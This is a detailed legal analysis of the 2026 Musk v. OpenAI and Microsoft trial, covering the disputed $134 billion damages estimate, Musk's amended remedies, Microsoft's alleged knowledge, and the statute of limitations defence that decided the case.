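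C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist, made the estimate by multiplying the value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50 to 75 percent. The business was worth $500 billion, so the nonprofit's 26.2 percent share was worth $131 billion. Half of that is $65.5 billion, which matches the lower figure for OpenAI in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026).

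The upper figure in Musk's notice, $109.43 billion, is harder to reproduce, because three quarters of $131 billion is about $98 billion. Wazzan presumably used a higher valuation or a larger nonprofit share for the top of his range.

For Microsoft, Wazzan assumed that 26.2 percent of its gains should have gone to the nonprofit, and again credited Musk with 50 to 75 percent of that. Dividing the published figures by these percentages shows roughly what he must have started from:

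| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Share credited to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Sought from OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Implied value of the nonprofit's stake | $131 billion | $146 billion |
| Sought from Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Implied gains by Microsoft | $102 billion | $128 billion |
| Total sought | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

OpenAI and Microsoft objected that Musk wanted up to 2,900 times what he had given. That multiple fits the top figure for OpenAI alone, and including Microsoft's part raises it to about 3,500.

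Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a startup, whose gains can be far larger than the original stake, according to Business Recorder. But an early investor buys shares at an agreed price, and Musk had bought none. Wazzan had to estimate what his contribution was worth, and he considered four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018. His lawyers said his $38 million was about 60 percent of its early funding.
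- The 51.2 percent stake proposed for him in 2017, in a for-profit company that the founders never created.
- His stake in xAI, which press reports put at 53 percent.
- His other contributions, such as recruiting staff, making introductions and lending his reputation.

*Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* (Belanger, 2026) gives these three percentages, all between 51 and 60. Only the fourth item seems able to raise the estimate to 75 percent, and Wazzan did not assign it a number.

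The 60 percent figure also depends on which years are counted. Musk's $38 million was 29 percent of the $133.2 million in contributions that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Wazzan considered the early money more important because he regarded it as seed funding. Yet almost $10 million of the $38 million came after Musk left the board.

### What the defendants said was wrong with the estimate

The two companies asked the judge to keep most of Wazzan's opinions from the jury. They argued this most fully in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), which Microsoft joined.

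They pointed out that the 2017 table of shareholdings assumed Musk would invest $100 million in the new company, which he never did. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had smaller holdings in the table because they were going to invest less. The percentages therefore reflected future investments, not what each founder had already done for the nonprofit. As for xAI, Wazzan had listed Musk's stakes in five companies and used only the largest.

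They also drew on Wazzan's deposition. Asked how much of the 50 to 75 percent came from donations and how much from everything else, he said, "I haven't parsed it out." He also hadn't estimated what Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or the staff had contributed. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was.

Wazzan's method left between a quarter and half of the nonprofit's stake for everyone other than Musk, and employees and investors own most of the business separately. The companies therefore exaggerated when they said it gave the scientists behind ChatGPT no credit at all. But Wazzan had not measured the others' share. He chose a number for Musk and left them the rest, so the companies were right that nobody could check the result.

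His fourth item also fits poorly with the January order. Recruiting and advising are services, and Gonzalez Rogers had allowed the unjust enrichment claim to proceed because it did not concern services. If the claim covered only Musk's money, his recruiting should not have increased the award.

The defendants also made a weaker point, that Wazzan had conceded he had no reason to think Musk expected a financial return when he donated. This hardly matters for disgorgement, because a trustee who profits from a breach must give up the profit whatever the donor hoped to get. Normally, though, the money would go back to the trust. Under Wazzan's plan, it would go to Musk. When the defendants' lawyers asked Wazzan how much of OpenAI's wrongful gain belonged to the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." Musk, who accused others of looting the charity, was asking for at least half of its stake in the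 business.

### "Or 2%"

At a hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers said jurors would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to The Information's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk*. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the range of 50 to 75 percent, she interjected, "or 2%." According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026), she found Wazzan's report "not particularly persuasive" but indicated that she would let him testify.

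She explained why in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). She had to decide whether Wazzan's method was reliable enough for jurors to hear, not whether she agreed with it. Valuing a startup is an unusual task and the facts were new, so she did not require a standard technique. If he had picked convenient factors, that would affect how much weight his testimony deserved. A damages expert may also assume that the defendants are liable and leave other witnesses to prove causation.

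Microsoft had objected that Wazzan never distinguished gains due to its own conduct from gains due to OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers held that he did not need to, because someone who aids a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. The jurors could decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm.

Microsoft had also complained that Wazzan double counted by calculating Musk's part of the nonprofit's stake and then adding part of Microsoft's stake, as if the nonprofit should have owned that too. The judge left the issue until after the trial, writing that "Musk cannot double recover."

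The judge's answer to the complaint that nobody could repeat the calculation was less convincing. She wrote that the report explained how the four factors led to the range, but she did not describe the steps, and Wazzan had testified that he could not divide the total between money and everything else. The risk to the defendants was limited, though, because she had said at the hearing that the jury's figure would probably be advisory and that she would set the amount herself.

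### The new list of remedies

Musk wrote on X after the hearing that he would "in no way enrich myself", Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit* reported. On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he put a similar promise into a court filing. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would seek nothing for himself and listed five orders he wanted if he won:

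- an injunction holding the nonprofit and the business to OpenAI's founding commitments, with the court supervising future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals that affected them
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit
- the transfer to the charity of the equity and other personal benefits the two men had obtained from the for-profit
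- the return to the charity of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's
- the reversal of OpenAI's conversion and its 2025 restructuring as a public benefit corporation

He called the last of these the most fundamental. He cited three merger cases to show that courts can undo completed transactions, including one in which the plaintiff sued four years after the deal closed. Those cases support unwinding transactions in general, but none involved a charity that had reorganised its own business.

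### Whether the new requests came too late

OpenAI responded three days later that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not replace it just before trial. *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's amended notice of remedies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) pointed out that in January he had reserved the right to seek an injunction but had not described one or said that any money would go to the nonprofit. He had declined to give details when OpenAI asked for them. At the March hearing, the judge told Musk's lawyer that Musk was not seeking any other kind of remedy, and the lawyer did not correct her.

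The request to undo the restructuring was the most open to this criticism. Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring when OpenAI disclosed its plans in September 2025, and he did not amend his complaint after the deal closed. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings.

Musk had also persuaded Gonzalez Rogers to keep most of the evidence about the attorneys general from the jury. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not what the offices decided. Molo had told her that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Two weeks after her ruling, Musk asked her to reverse the transaction that the attorneys general had reviewed. OpenAI slightly overstated the attorneys general's position by saying that they had approved the transaction, but their review would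 still have been important evidence on whether to undo it.

### Whether the claim belonged to the charity

OpenAI's other main objection was that the new claims for money were derivative, meaning that Musk was suing on the nonprofit's behalf to recover what belonged to it. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed his derivative claims in 2025 because he lacked standing.

This objection is weaker against the charitable trust claim than against unjust enrichment. A person who enforces a charitable trust ordinarily wants its property returned to charitable use, so it would be odd if a donor with standing could sue only for himself. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which Musk cited, lets a plaintiff with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach. Gonzalez Rogers had already found Musk had standing under that section.

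In an unjust enrichment claim, by contrast, the plaintiff asks for the return of a benefit he supplied. Musk's lawyers had argued before the trial that he wanted to recover a benefit the defendants had received "from him". Paying the charity would not seem to return that benefit to Musk, especially since the charity had received his gifts.

OpenAI separately argued that Musk could not ask the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. Under section 5223 of the same code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. Musk was none of these, and the attorney general had brought both of the removal cases he cited. OpenAI was relying on section 5223 even though it had earlier argued that section 5142 did not apply to it as a Delaware corporation. But Musk could not easily use this against OpenAI, since he was relying on California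 law himself.

In late April filings, Musk said he would prefer any award to go directly to the OpenAI charity. He "irrevocably commits to that remedy if it is available", according to MLex. That commitment would not apply if the judge agreed with OpenAI that the remedy was unavailable.

### The $134 billion after April

The change of recipient also undermined Wazzan's estimate. He had calculated gains by the nonprofit and Microsoft, and had told the defendants' lawyers that he had not done so for Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI entity. Musk now wanted those others to pay the nonprofit, but had no expert figure for what they owed.

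Some of the missing numbers emerged at trial. Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). If the judge reached the remedies stage, she would have a possible amount for one defendant, but Musk would still have had to show how much of it came from a breach.

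Bloomberg still used the old total during closing arguments, reporting that Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. By Wazzan's own account, about $109 billion of that was a gain the nonprofit already had.

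## What Microsoft knew

Musk also wanted up to $25 billion from Microsoft, which had promised him nothing and received none of his donations. The judge had dismissed his unjust enrichment claim against the company, so he could recover that money only by proving that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty, meaning that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders wrong him.

Gonzalez Rogers took the test from *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, a 2005 California appeals court decision, according to FindLaw's text of the January order. Under that test, a defendant is liable if it knows that someone else is breaching a duty and gives that person substantial help or encouragement. Microsoft's motion challenged only the knowledge requirement, so the judge did not have to consider whether investing about $13 billion was substantial help.

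### Knowledge and suspicion

Under *Casey*, a defendant must have actual knowledge of "the specific primary wrong" it helped with. A vague suspicion, which a federal court in California described in 2014 as "a hunch that something fishy was going on", is not enough. The rule protects companies that deal with wrongdoers in the ordinary course of business. For example, a bank handles payments for thousands of customers, and some transfers will look odd. If suspicion were enough, the bank might be liable for any theft that passed through an account.

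Defendants seldom admit what they knew, so a plaintiff can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Gonzalez Rogers cited *Martinez v. Bank of America* (2000) to support the point that such evidence can show that a defendant "must have known" the relevant facts, though she noted that the court in *Martinez* was discussing whether the defendant owed a duty of care, which is a different question. "Must have known" is stricter than "should have known", which would cover a company that was merely careless.

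Microsoft added that it could not have intended to help with a breach it knew nothing about. The judge replied that the claim has no separate intent requirement. A defendant only has to intend the actions that help the breach, and nobody disputed that Microsoft meant to invest.

### The evidence the judge called "considerable"

The best-known item was an email Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent on 7 March 2018. Musk had left OpenAI's board about two weeks earlier, and Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine learning talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

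Scott had raised the same objection that Musk later took to court, but he was commenting on a different plan from the capped-profit company that OpenAI created a year later. He was also already critical of OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the court exhibits that he had complained earlier that year that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI.

The second item was notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020, the month after Musk publicly complained about Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model. According to the notes, the executives were wary of getting "caught up in something", since "we are effectively owning". The phrase breaks off there, and the judge presumed the missing word was OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".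 GeekWire took this as a discussion of how the relationship looked from outside. The notes show that Nadella knew Musk was unhappy, but not that he thought Musk had any legal right to object.

The judge also relied on documents showing what Microsoft knew about OpenAI more generally. A slide deck from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. Other evidence showed that Microsoft executives knew he was a major donor. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans that aimed in part to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit means a charity serving private interests instead of the public.

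That last phrase is awkward for Microsoft because it shows Microsoft knew that OpenAI saw a legal risk in its own structure. But the risk concerned the rules for charities in general, not the terms of Musk's gifts. Altman shared the plans after Microsoft had made its 2019 and 2021 investments, so they don't show what Microsoft knew when it made those investments.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote another email in July 2019, just before the first investment, which Gonzalez Rogers did not mention. She wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but called it "Sam's call". The email supports Musk's complaint that the cap was illusory. It also suggests that Microsoft understood the cap better than Musk did, since there was no evidence that Altman had told Musk the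 details.

### Microsoft's evidence

Microsoft relied heavily on its contracts. In the 2019 and 2021 agreements, the OpenAI entities stated that they had authority to sign and that the deals would not breach any obligation to a third party. OpenAI gave a similar assurance in 2023. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status disclosed no agreement with Musk, and before trial no witness had testified that anyone told Microsoft about duties to him.

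The judge held that this evidence "only contradicts" Musk's version and did not negate the documents supporting it. That was enough for Musk to survive summary judgment, because a juror could believe either that Microsoft had trusted OpenAI's assurances or that its executives had worked out for themselves that the donors were being wronged.

The lack of testimony helped Microsoft more than the documents did. Musk had to prove knowledge, and none of the people who might have told Microsoft about his terms said that they had. The tax application predates the assurances Altman and Brockman gave Musk in 2017, so it could not have mentioned them. The contracts show what OpenAI told Microsoft, which is not quite the same as what Microsoft believed.

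### Knowing a mission and knowing a duty

Musk's documents showed that Microsoft knew OpenAI was a nonprofit with a public mission, that Musk was a large donor, and that OpenAI was moving into business. All of that could be true even if no charitable trust existed, because a trust depended on the terms Musk had attached to his donations. Microsoft could have known OpenAI's mission without knowing what Musk and Altman had agreed.

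Musk could reply that Microsoft did not need to know the phrase "charitable trust". If its executives understood that donors had given money on condition that OpenAI stay open and nonprofit, a juror could find that they knew the facts that created the duty. Scott's email is the closest evidence of this, because he was writing about what the donors had paid for. But the phrases "I wonder" and "I can't imagine" suggest he was guessing, and he called his objection ideological. Taken alone, the email resembles the suspicion that *Casey* treats as insufficient.

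Gonzalez Rogers considered the evidence as a whole and found that it went "beyond vague suspicion". She also described the alleged breach broadly, as a breach of duties to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk". That made knowledge easier to infer, since Microsoft could have known what donors in general expected without knowing anything about Musk's terms. But Musk's trust claim depended on those terms. Letting the claim against Microsoft go to trial was defensible under the lenient test for summary judgment, but that claim was probably the weakest of the five that survived.

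The timing of the alleged breach caused a further problem. In March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded Musk's contention that all of Microsoft's investments had helped OpenAI breach its duties to him. Piedmont Exedra reported that at trial he said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not seemed a problem and that the defendants "stole the charity" with the 2023 deal. If the breach happened in 2023, nobody at Microsoft could have known of it in 2018 or 2020, and the Scott email and the October notes would show only that executives had expected trouble.

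### From fiduciary duty to charitable trust

In January the judge called this claim aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, and she still referred to fiduciary duties in her pretrial order of 25 March. But at jury selection on 27 April, GeekWire reported, she told prospective jurors that Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. The claim still had that name when the jurors began deliberating.

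The most likely explanation for the new name is that the judge had dismissed the constructive fraud claim three days before jury selection. That claim also involved a fiduciary duty, and its dismissal left the alleged breach of trust as the only breach of duty Microsoft could have aided. The change made little difference to what Musk had to prove, because in January she had already based OpenAI's fiduciary duty on the alleged trust. But the new name made it clearer that the case against Microsoft depended on there being a trust.

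Microsoft's lead trial lawyer, Russell Cohen, told jurors in his opening statement that Microsoft could be liable only if a charitable trust existed, OpenAI's leaders breached it, and Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially participated in it, according to Local News Matters. Microsoft disputed all four points at trial, although in January it had challenged only whether it knew.

### Nadella and the risk Microsoft took

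Cohen said Microsoft had investigated OpenAI extensively before investing and did not know that Musk's gifts came with what he called a "Forever Nonprofit" condition. He later explained in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that when witnesses described OpenAI's early years, Microsoft's lawyers wanted to know only whether Microsoft was involved and whether anyone had told it what was happening. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in her deposition that she never told anyone at Microsoft about restrictions on Musk's donations. Microsoft's lawyers discovered that her answer was audible on the video but missing from the official transcript.

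Nadella testified on 11 May. Microsoft lawyer Jay Jurata asked him whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, then asked the same about the 2020 licence for GPT-3 and the $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella said no each time and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers, according to GeekWire.

This testimony helped Microsoft less than it sounded, because Musk had publicly objected to the GPT-3 licence and Nadella was discussing Musk's views with colleagues within weeks. It was more useful on the narrower point that Musk had never told Microsoft about any conditions on his donations. Dechert (2026), which represented Microsoft, later claimed that Nadella had confirmed that "no conditions were ever placed on Musk's donations". Nadella could not confirm that, since he could speak only about what Microsoft had heard.

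Nadella also emphasised the risk, calling the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Musk's lawyers confronted him with a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a $92 billion return on about $13 billion. The caps on the three investments ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion) add up to exactly $92 billion, so the figure may have been a ceiling as much as a forecast. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero. The investments "worked out well because we took the risk", he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

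The risk Microsoft took gave the jurors an innocent explanation for how much it received, but risk is not a defence to this claim, because a company can gamble on a deal it knows is wrong. On cross-examination, Nadella conceded that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. The concession supported Musk's argument that the nonprofit had become a shell, though it came too late to show what Nadella had thought in 2019 or 2023.

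### Scott explains his email

Scott testified on 13 May, the last day of evidence. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue its commercial plans, and had not meant to raise larger questions about its mission. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit and joining the nonprofit's board. In June 2019, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the first $1 billion. *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) described Scott as wanting the deal so that Microsoft could stay competitive.

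The dinner plausibly explains why Scott stopped worrying, but his account has gaps. He had written about "donors" in the plural, and he could not tell from Hoffman's approval what the others thought. Whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue its plans is also close to the question in Musk's lawsuit. Scott said that when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier message in which a colleague wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott's own email had described the donors as funding "an open effort".

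Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company's investigation had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Musk's lawyer asked Scott whether Microsoft had checked that the arrangement complied with nonprofit law, and Scott said he didn't know because others had handled the legal work. Musk had no expert to criticise the investigation because he had agreed before the trial that David Schizer, his nonprofit specialist, would not testify about Microsoft's conduct. Even proof that the investigation was careless would not have won the claim, because it would not have shown actual knowledge.

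Musk's side had better evidence that Microsoft had given substantial help. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had once contributed 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit. He said this gave Microsoft effective approval rights over major transactions, but that it had never refused a request. Microsoft had also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Molo said in his closing argument that Microsoft's $13 billion had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves. Microsoft replied that its money and computers had enabled OpenAI to pursue its mission. Both claims could be true, depending on what the trust required.

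Cohen told the jurors that the quarrel between Musk and Altman was essentially none of Microsoft's business. He closed by reminding them of Musk's 2020 complaint, which he said showed that Musk had sued too late. The jurors never reached the question of what Microsoft knew. Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft failed because the trust claim did.

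## Whether Musk sued too late

Cohen's closing point about Musk's 2020 complaint relied on a statute of limitations, a legal deadline for filing a claim. OpenAI used the same defence, which was dangerous for Musk because a late claim fails even if every accusation in it is true.

### How the deadlines worked

The deadline for suing normally starts to run once everything needed for the claim has happened. Gonzalez Rogers took that rule from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision, according to FindLaw's text of the January order. *Aryeh* also recognises an exception called the discovery rule, under which the deadline does not start to run until the plaintiff discovers the claim or "has reason to discover" it.

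Having reason to discover a claim requires much less than knowing about it. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI quoted *Vera v. REL-BC*, a 2021 California appeal decision, under which the limitations period starts once the plaintiff learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". For example, a donor who sees a charity selling off its buildings cannot wait ten years to sue and then argue that he never looked at the accounts.

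Subburam (2026) explained in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* that, at trial, OpenAI first had to show that the alleged harm occurred before the cutoff date. Musk then had to show that he had not known of facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious, and could not have found them with reasonable diligence. Subburam used AI to draft the legal arguments in the post, but California courts usually divide the burden of proof this way.

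Counting back from the day Musk sued each defendant gives the cutoff for each claim:

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Time allowed | Too late if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI defendants) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI defendants) | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |
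| Fraud and constructive fraud (withdrawn before trial) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |

Some published accounts get these dates or time limits wrong. Piedmont Exedra gives Microsoft's cutoff as both November 2021 and November 2022. The 2021 date is right, because the same article reports that the judge told jurors to allow three years for that claim. The Ringer reverses the limits for the other two claims, giving two years for the trust claim and three for unjust enrichment.

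Musk first sued in state court in February 2024, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Counting from that lawsuit would have moved OpenAI's cutoffs back by only about five months, and the main evidence against him predated even those earlier cutoffs.

### What Musk knew before August 2021

OpenAI argued that the limitations period began in either 2017, when Musk, by his own testimony, already suspected a swindle, or 2019, for which OpenAI had a series of documents.

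On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet summarizing the proposed terms for investors in OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary. Musk did not respond. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement and told him that the new company had raised its first round of funding, led by "Reid and Vinod", apparently Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Musk again did not respond. Five days later, after press coverage of the launch, he asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

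OpenAI's lawyers said Musk sent this message in response to the draft, while the judge said he was responding to the press. The difference hardly matters for the deadline, because in both accounts Musk knew by March 2019 that OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, and he did not want people to think he was one of them. OpenAI argued that he had taken "steps to protect his interests, without crying 'fraud' for years". In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment.

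OpenAI's list also included Musk's February 2018 proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla. The proposal is little evidence of whether he sued too late, because it does not show what he knew about the plans of the people who stayed.

Musk's tweets of September 2020 were better evidence than any of this. He wrote that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". More than ten months before the earliest cutoff, he publicly complained about a breach of one of his alleged terms, open source, and came close to complaining about the other, nonprofit status.

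Yet in her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers mentioned the tweets only in her account of Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. In her discussion of the fraud deadline, the latest evidence she listed for OpenAI was from July 2019. The tweets became much more prominent at trial.

### Why Musk said 2023

Musk replied that he discovered the truth only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He argued that OpenAI turned into a business gradually, and that no early step was enough to reveal the change. A capped-profit subsidiary controlled by a nonprofit, for example, might have been just a way for the charity to raise money.

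Musk also said that OpenAI had hidden the important details. He called its public disclosures "bare bones". The judge had seen no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or of the transfer of staff and intellectual property. In March 2019, Altman had told him that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit". Someone who trusted Altman could take that to mean that the investors were behaving more like donors.

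Musk's argument is stronger for the transfer of staff and intellectual property than for the profit cap. OpenAI had announced the 100-fold cap for its first investors, so anyone who read the announcement could see that those investors might make enormous profits, even without knowing the cap for the whole partnership. "Never expect a profit" is also hard to take literally in a message about a "capped-profit" company. But a donor who had left the organisation could not easily see how much the nonprofit had handed over, which was arguably the most important fact.

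Musk's claim that he had not discovered the "true extent" of the wrong until 2023 also faced a legal difficulty, because under the discovery rule the limitations period can start before a plaintiff knows the full extent of a wrong. If he knew enough in 2019 or 2020 to make a reasonable person ask questions, the period started then, and he would be treated as knowing whatever those questions would have revealed. As a former co-chair, he was better placed to ask than an ordinary donor. The judge also noted that people close to him had received information about OpenAI's plans.

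### Why the judge could not decide in January

On summary judgment, Gonzalez Rogers did not have to choose between 2019 and 2023. She cited *SEC v. Seaboard*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in 1982 that a party asking a court to decide without a trial when someone had notice of fraud faces an "extremely difficult burden".

OpenAI treated Altman's March 2019 message to Musk as a disclosure because Altman told him about a for-profit company and its investors, while Musk treated it as part of the deception because Altman also told him that nobody expected a profit. The judge called these "competing narratives" and left them to the jury.

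OpenAI made a simpler argument against the unjust enrichment claim, that the time limit for suing starts to run no later than the plaintiff's last payment. It cited *Wu v. Sunrider*, a 2018 decision by a federal court in California. Musk last paid on 14 September 2020, so a two-year limit would have expired in September 2022, almost two years before he sued. The three-year limit for claims based on fraud would have expired in September 2023. Gonzalez Rogers held that the discovery rule applied to this claim as well, and that the claim would survive if Musk had no reason to know of it until 2023, which the parties disputed.

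The judge did not discuss whether the charitable trust claim was late because OpenAI's lawyers had not argued in their motion that it was. They raised the deadline against the fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment claims, but against the trust claim they argued only that Musk lacked standing and that no trust existed. They did not explain in the motion why they left the deadline out.

Because OpenAI had not raised this defence, the January order did not rule on the issue that later defeated Musk's main claim, and the claim went to the jury. OpenAI could still use the defence at trial. The judge would probably have left the issue to the jury even if OpenAI had raised it earlier, since the trust claim had the same three-year period as fraud and depended on much the same evidence.

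Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers excluded one piece of evidence on timing. Musk wanted to use posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. Musk's lawyers said the posts tended to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation sooner. In her 25 March order, Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk himself had said he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had transformed, and hired lawyers to investigate, so posts from the following year could not help explain when he found out.

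At trial, doubt about the dates no longer automatically helped Musk. If OpenAI showed that the harm came before the cutoff, he had to persuade the jurors that he could not have discovered it in time.

### Musk's three phases

Musk testified on 29 April that his faith in OpenAI had gone through three phases. He was at first "enthusiastically supportive", then "a little uncertain", and finally felt that "they were looting the nonprofit", Michigan Public reported. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dated the last change to late 2022, when, Musk said, he thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise."

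Late 2022 falls after all three cutoffs, though only by a few months for unjust enrichment, and slightly before the 2023 announcement Musk had relied on before the trial. The second phase, when he was uncertain, was a bigger problem. Reasonable suspicion is enough to start the limitations period, and a donor who is unsure whether a charity is keeping its promises arguably has reason to investigate. Musk needed the jurors to regard his uncertainty as too mild to count, but the September 2020 tweets, which presumably belong to that phase, do not sound mild.

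Katie Baker of The Ringer, who attended the first and last weeks of the trial, thought Musk's explanation was "lazily executed" and did not seem to hold the jury's attention. She observed that the third phase began "conveniently" around 2022.

On cross-examination, Savitt focused on the 2018 term sheet. He suggested that Musk's trial testimony about what he had read differed from his earlier sworn testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk conceded, "I didn't read the whole document." It was apparently four pages long, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). When Molo questioned him again, Musk repeated that he "did not read the fine print" (Lopatto, 2026).

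Musk's failure to read the document was a poor excuse, because the test includes what he should have known. His better answer was that the terms would not have alarmed him anyway. According to Subburam, Musk testified that "if you've got a capped profit situation, it hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal". Molo also asked him about Altman's message, forwarded to him by Zilis, that investors should never expect a profit. "I assumed he meant what he said," Musk replied.

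Savitt got Musk to acknowledge that he had known about Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 and had written the 2020 tweets. Savitt also had Musk confirm when his quarterly gifts and rent payments stopped, to suggest that Musk had lost confidence long before he sued. Musk said Altman had texted him after the tweets that OpenAI was "staying on the mission as a non-profit".

Musk could point to the text message to explain why he waited after 2020, since he had raised a concern and received an answer. But the message also confirmed that he had a concern, and jurors could reasonably have expected him to do more to investigate it than accept the word of the man who ran the company.

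When Molo cross-examined Altman, he went through terms that OpenAI and Microsoft had negotiated after 2020, none of which were on the 2018 term sheet. Lopatto (2026) doubted that this was the best use of Molo's time, since nobody could have listed terms that did not yet exist. But the point was useful to Musk's argument that he sued in time, because if those later terms were the breach, he could not have discovered it in 2018 even by reading the term sheet carefully.

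### The closing arguments

Molo told the jurors that the 2023 deal was a "horse of a different color". Musk's side pointed out that the deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a larger long-term stake, Law360 reported. Molo said the evidence did not support the deadline defence and warned that the other side would "wave around emails or term sheets".

The earlier deals make his distinction less clear. Microsoft had already gained a share of profits and some commercial rights in 2019, and the March 2021 agreement expanded those rights. Jurors could have seen the 2023 deal as a new kind of arrangement because of its size and breadth, or as a much bigger version of one Musk had accepted twice.

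In his opening statement, Savitt had accused Musk of waiting until xAI was a competitor before he sued, according to Courthouse News. Musk launched xAI in 2023, the same year he said he discovered the breach. His motive was not part of the legal test, and being a competitor did not in itself make his suit late. But jurors could infer from the timing that he had delayed for some reason other than not knowing about the breach.

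In his closing argument, Savitt said that deadlines protect defendants from "opportunistic lawsuits" and that people forget things if a plaintiff waits too long. His team had counted 150 to 200 times when witnesses said they did not remember something, and he said nearly all of these were on Musk's side. This illustrated well why deadlines exist, but it did not prove that Musk had missed one.

The defendants also had a defence called laches, which can defeat a claim if the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the defendant. Laches has no fixed deadline, so they could still have relied on it if the jurors had found that Musk met the statutory deadlines. Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the verdict form treated laches separately and that the jurors did not reach it.

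### The tension on each side

The defendants told the jurors that they had done nothing wrong and also that Musk had known about the alleged wrong for years. Piedmont Exedra called this "delicate", though not completely contradictory. Defendants may argue in the alternative, so OpenAI could say that even if creating a for-profit company was a breach, Musk had heard about it in 2018 and 2019. Its evidence of disclosure helped both arguments, because the more Altman had told Musk, the harder it was to believe that OpenAI had deceived him.

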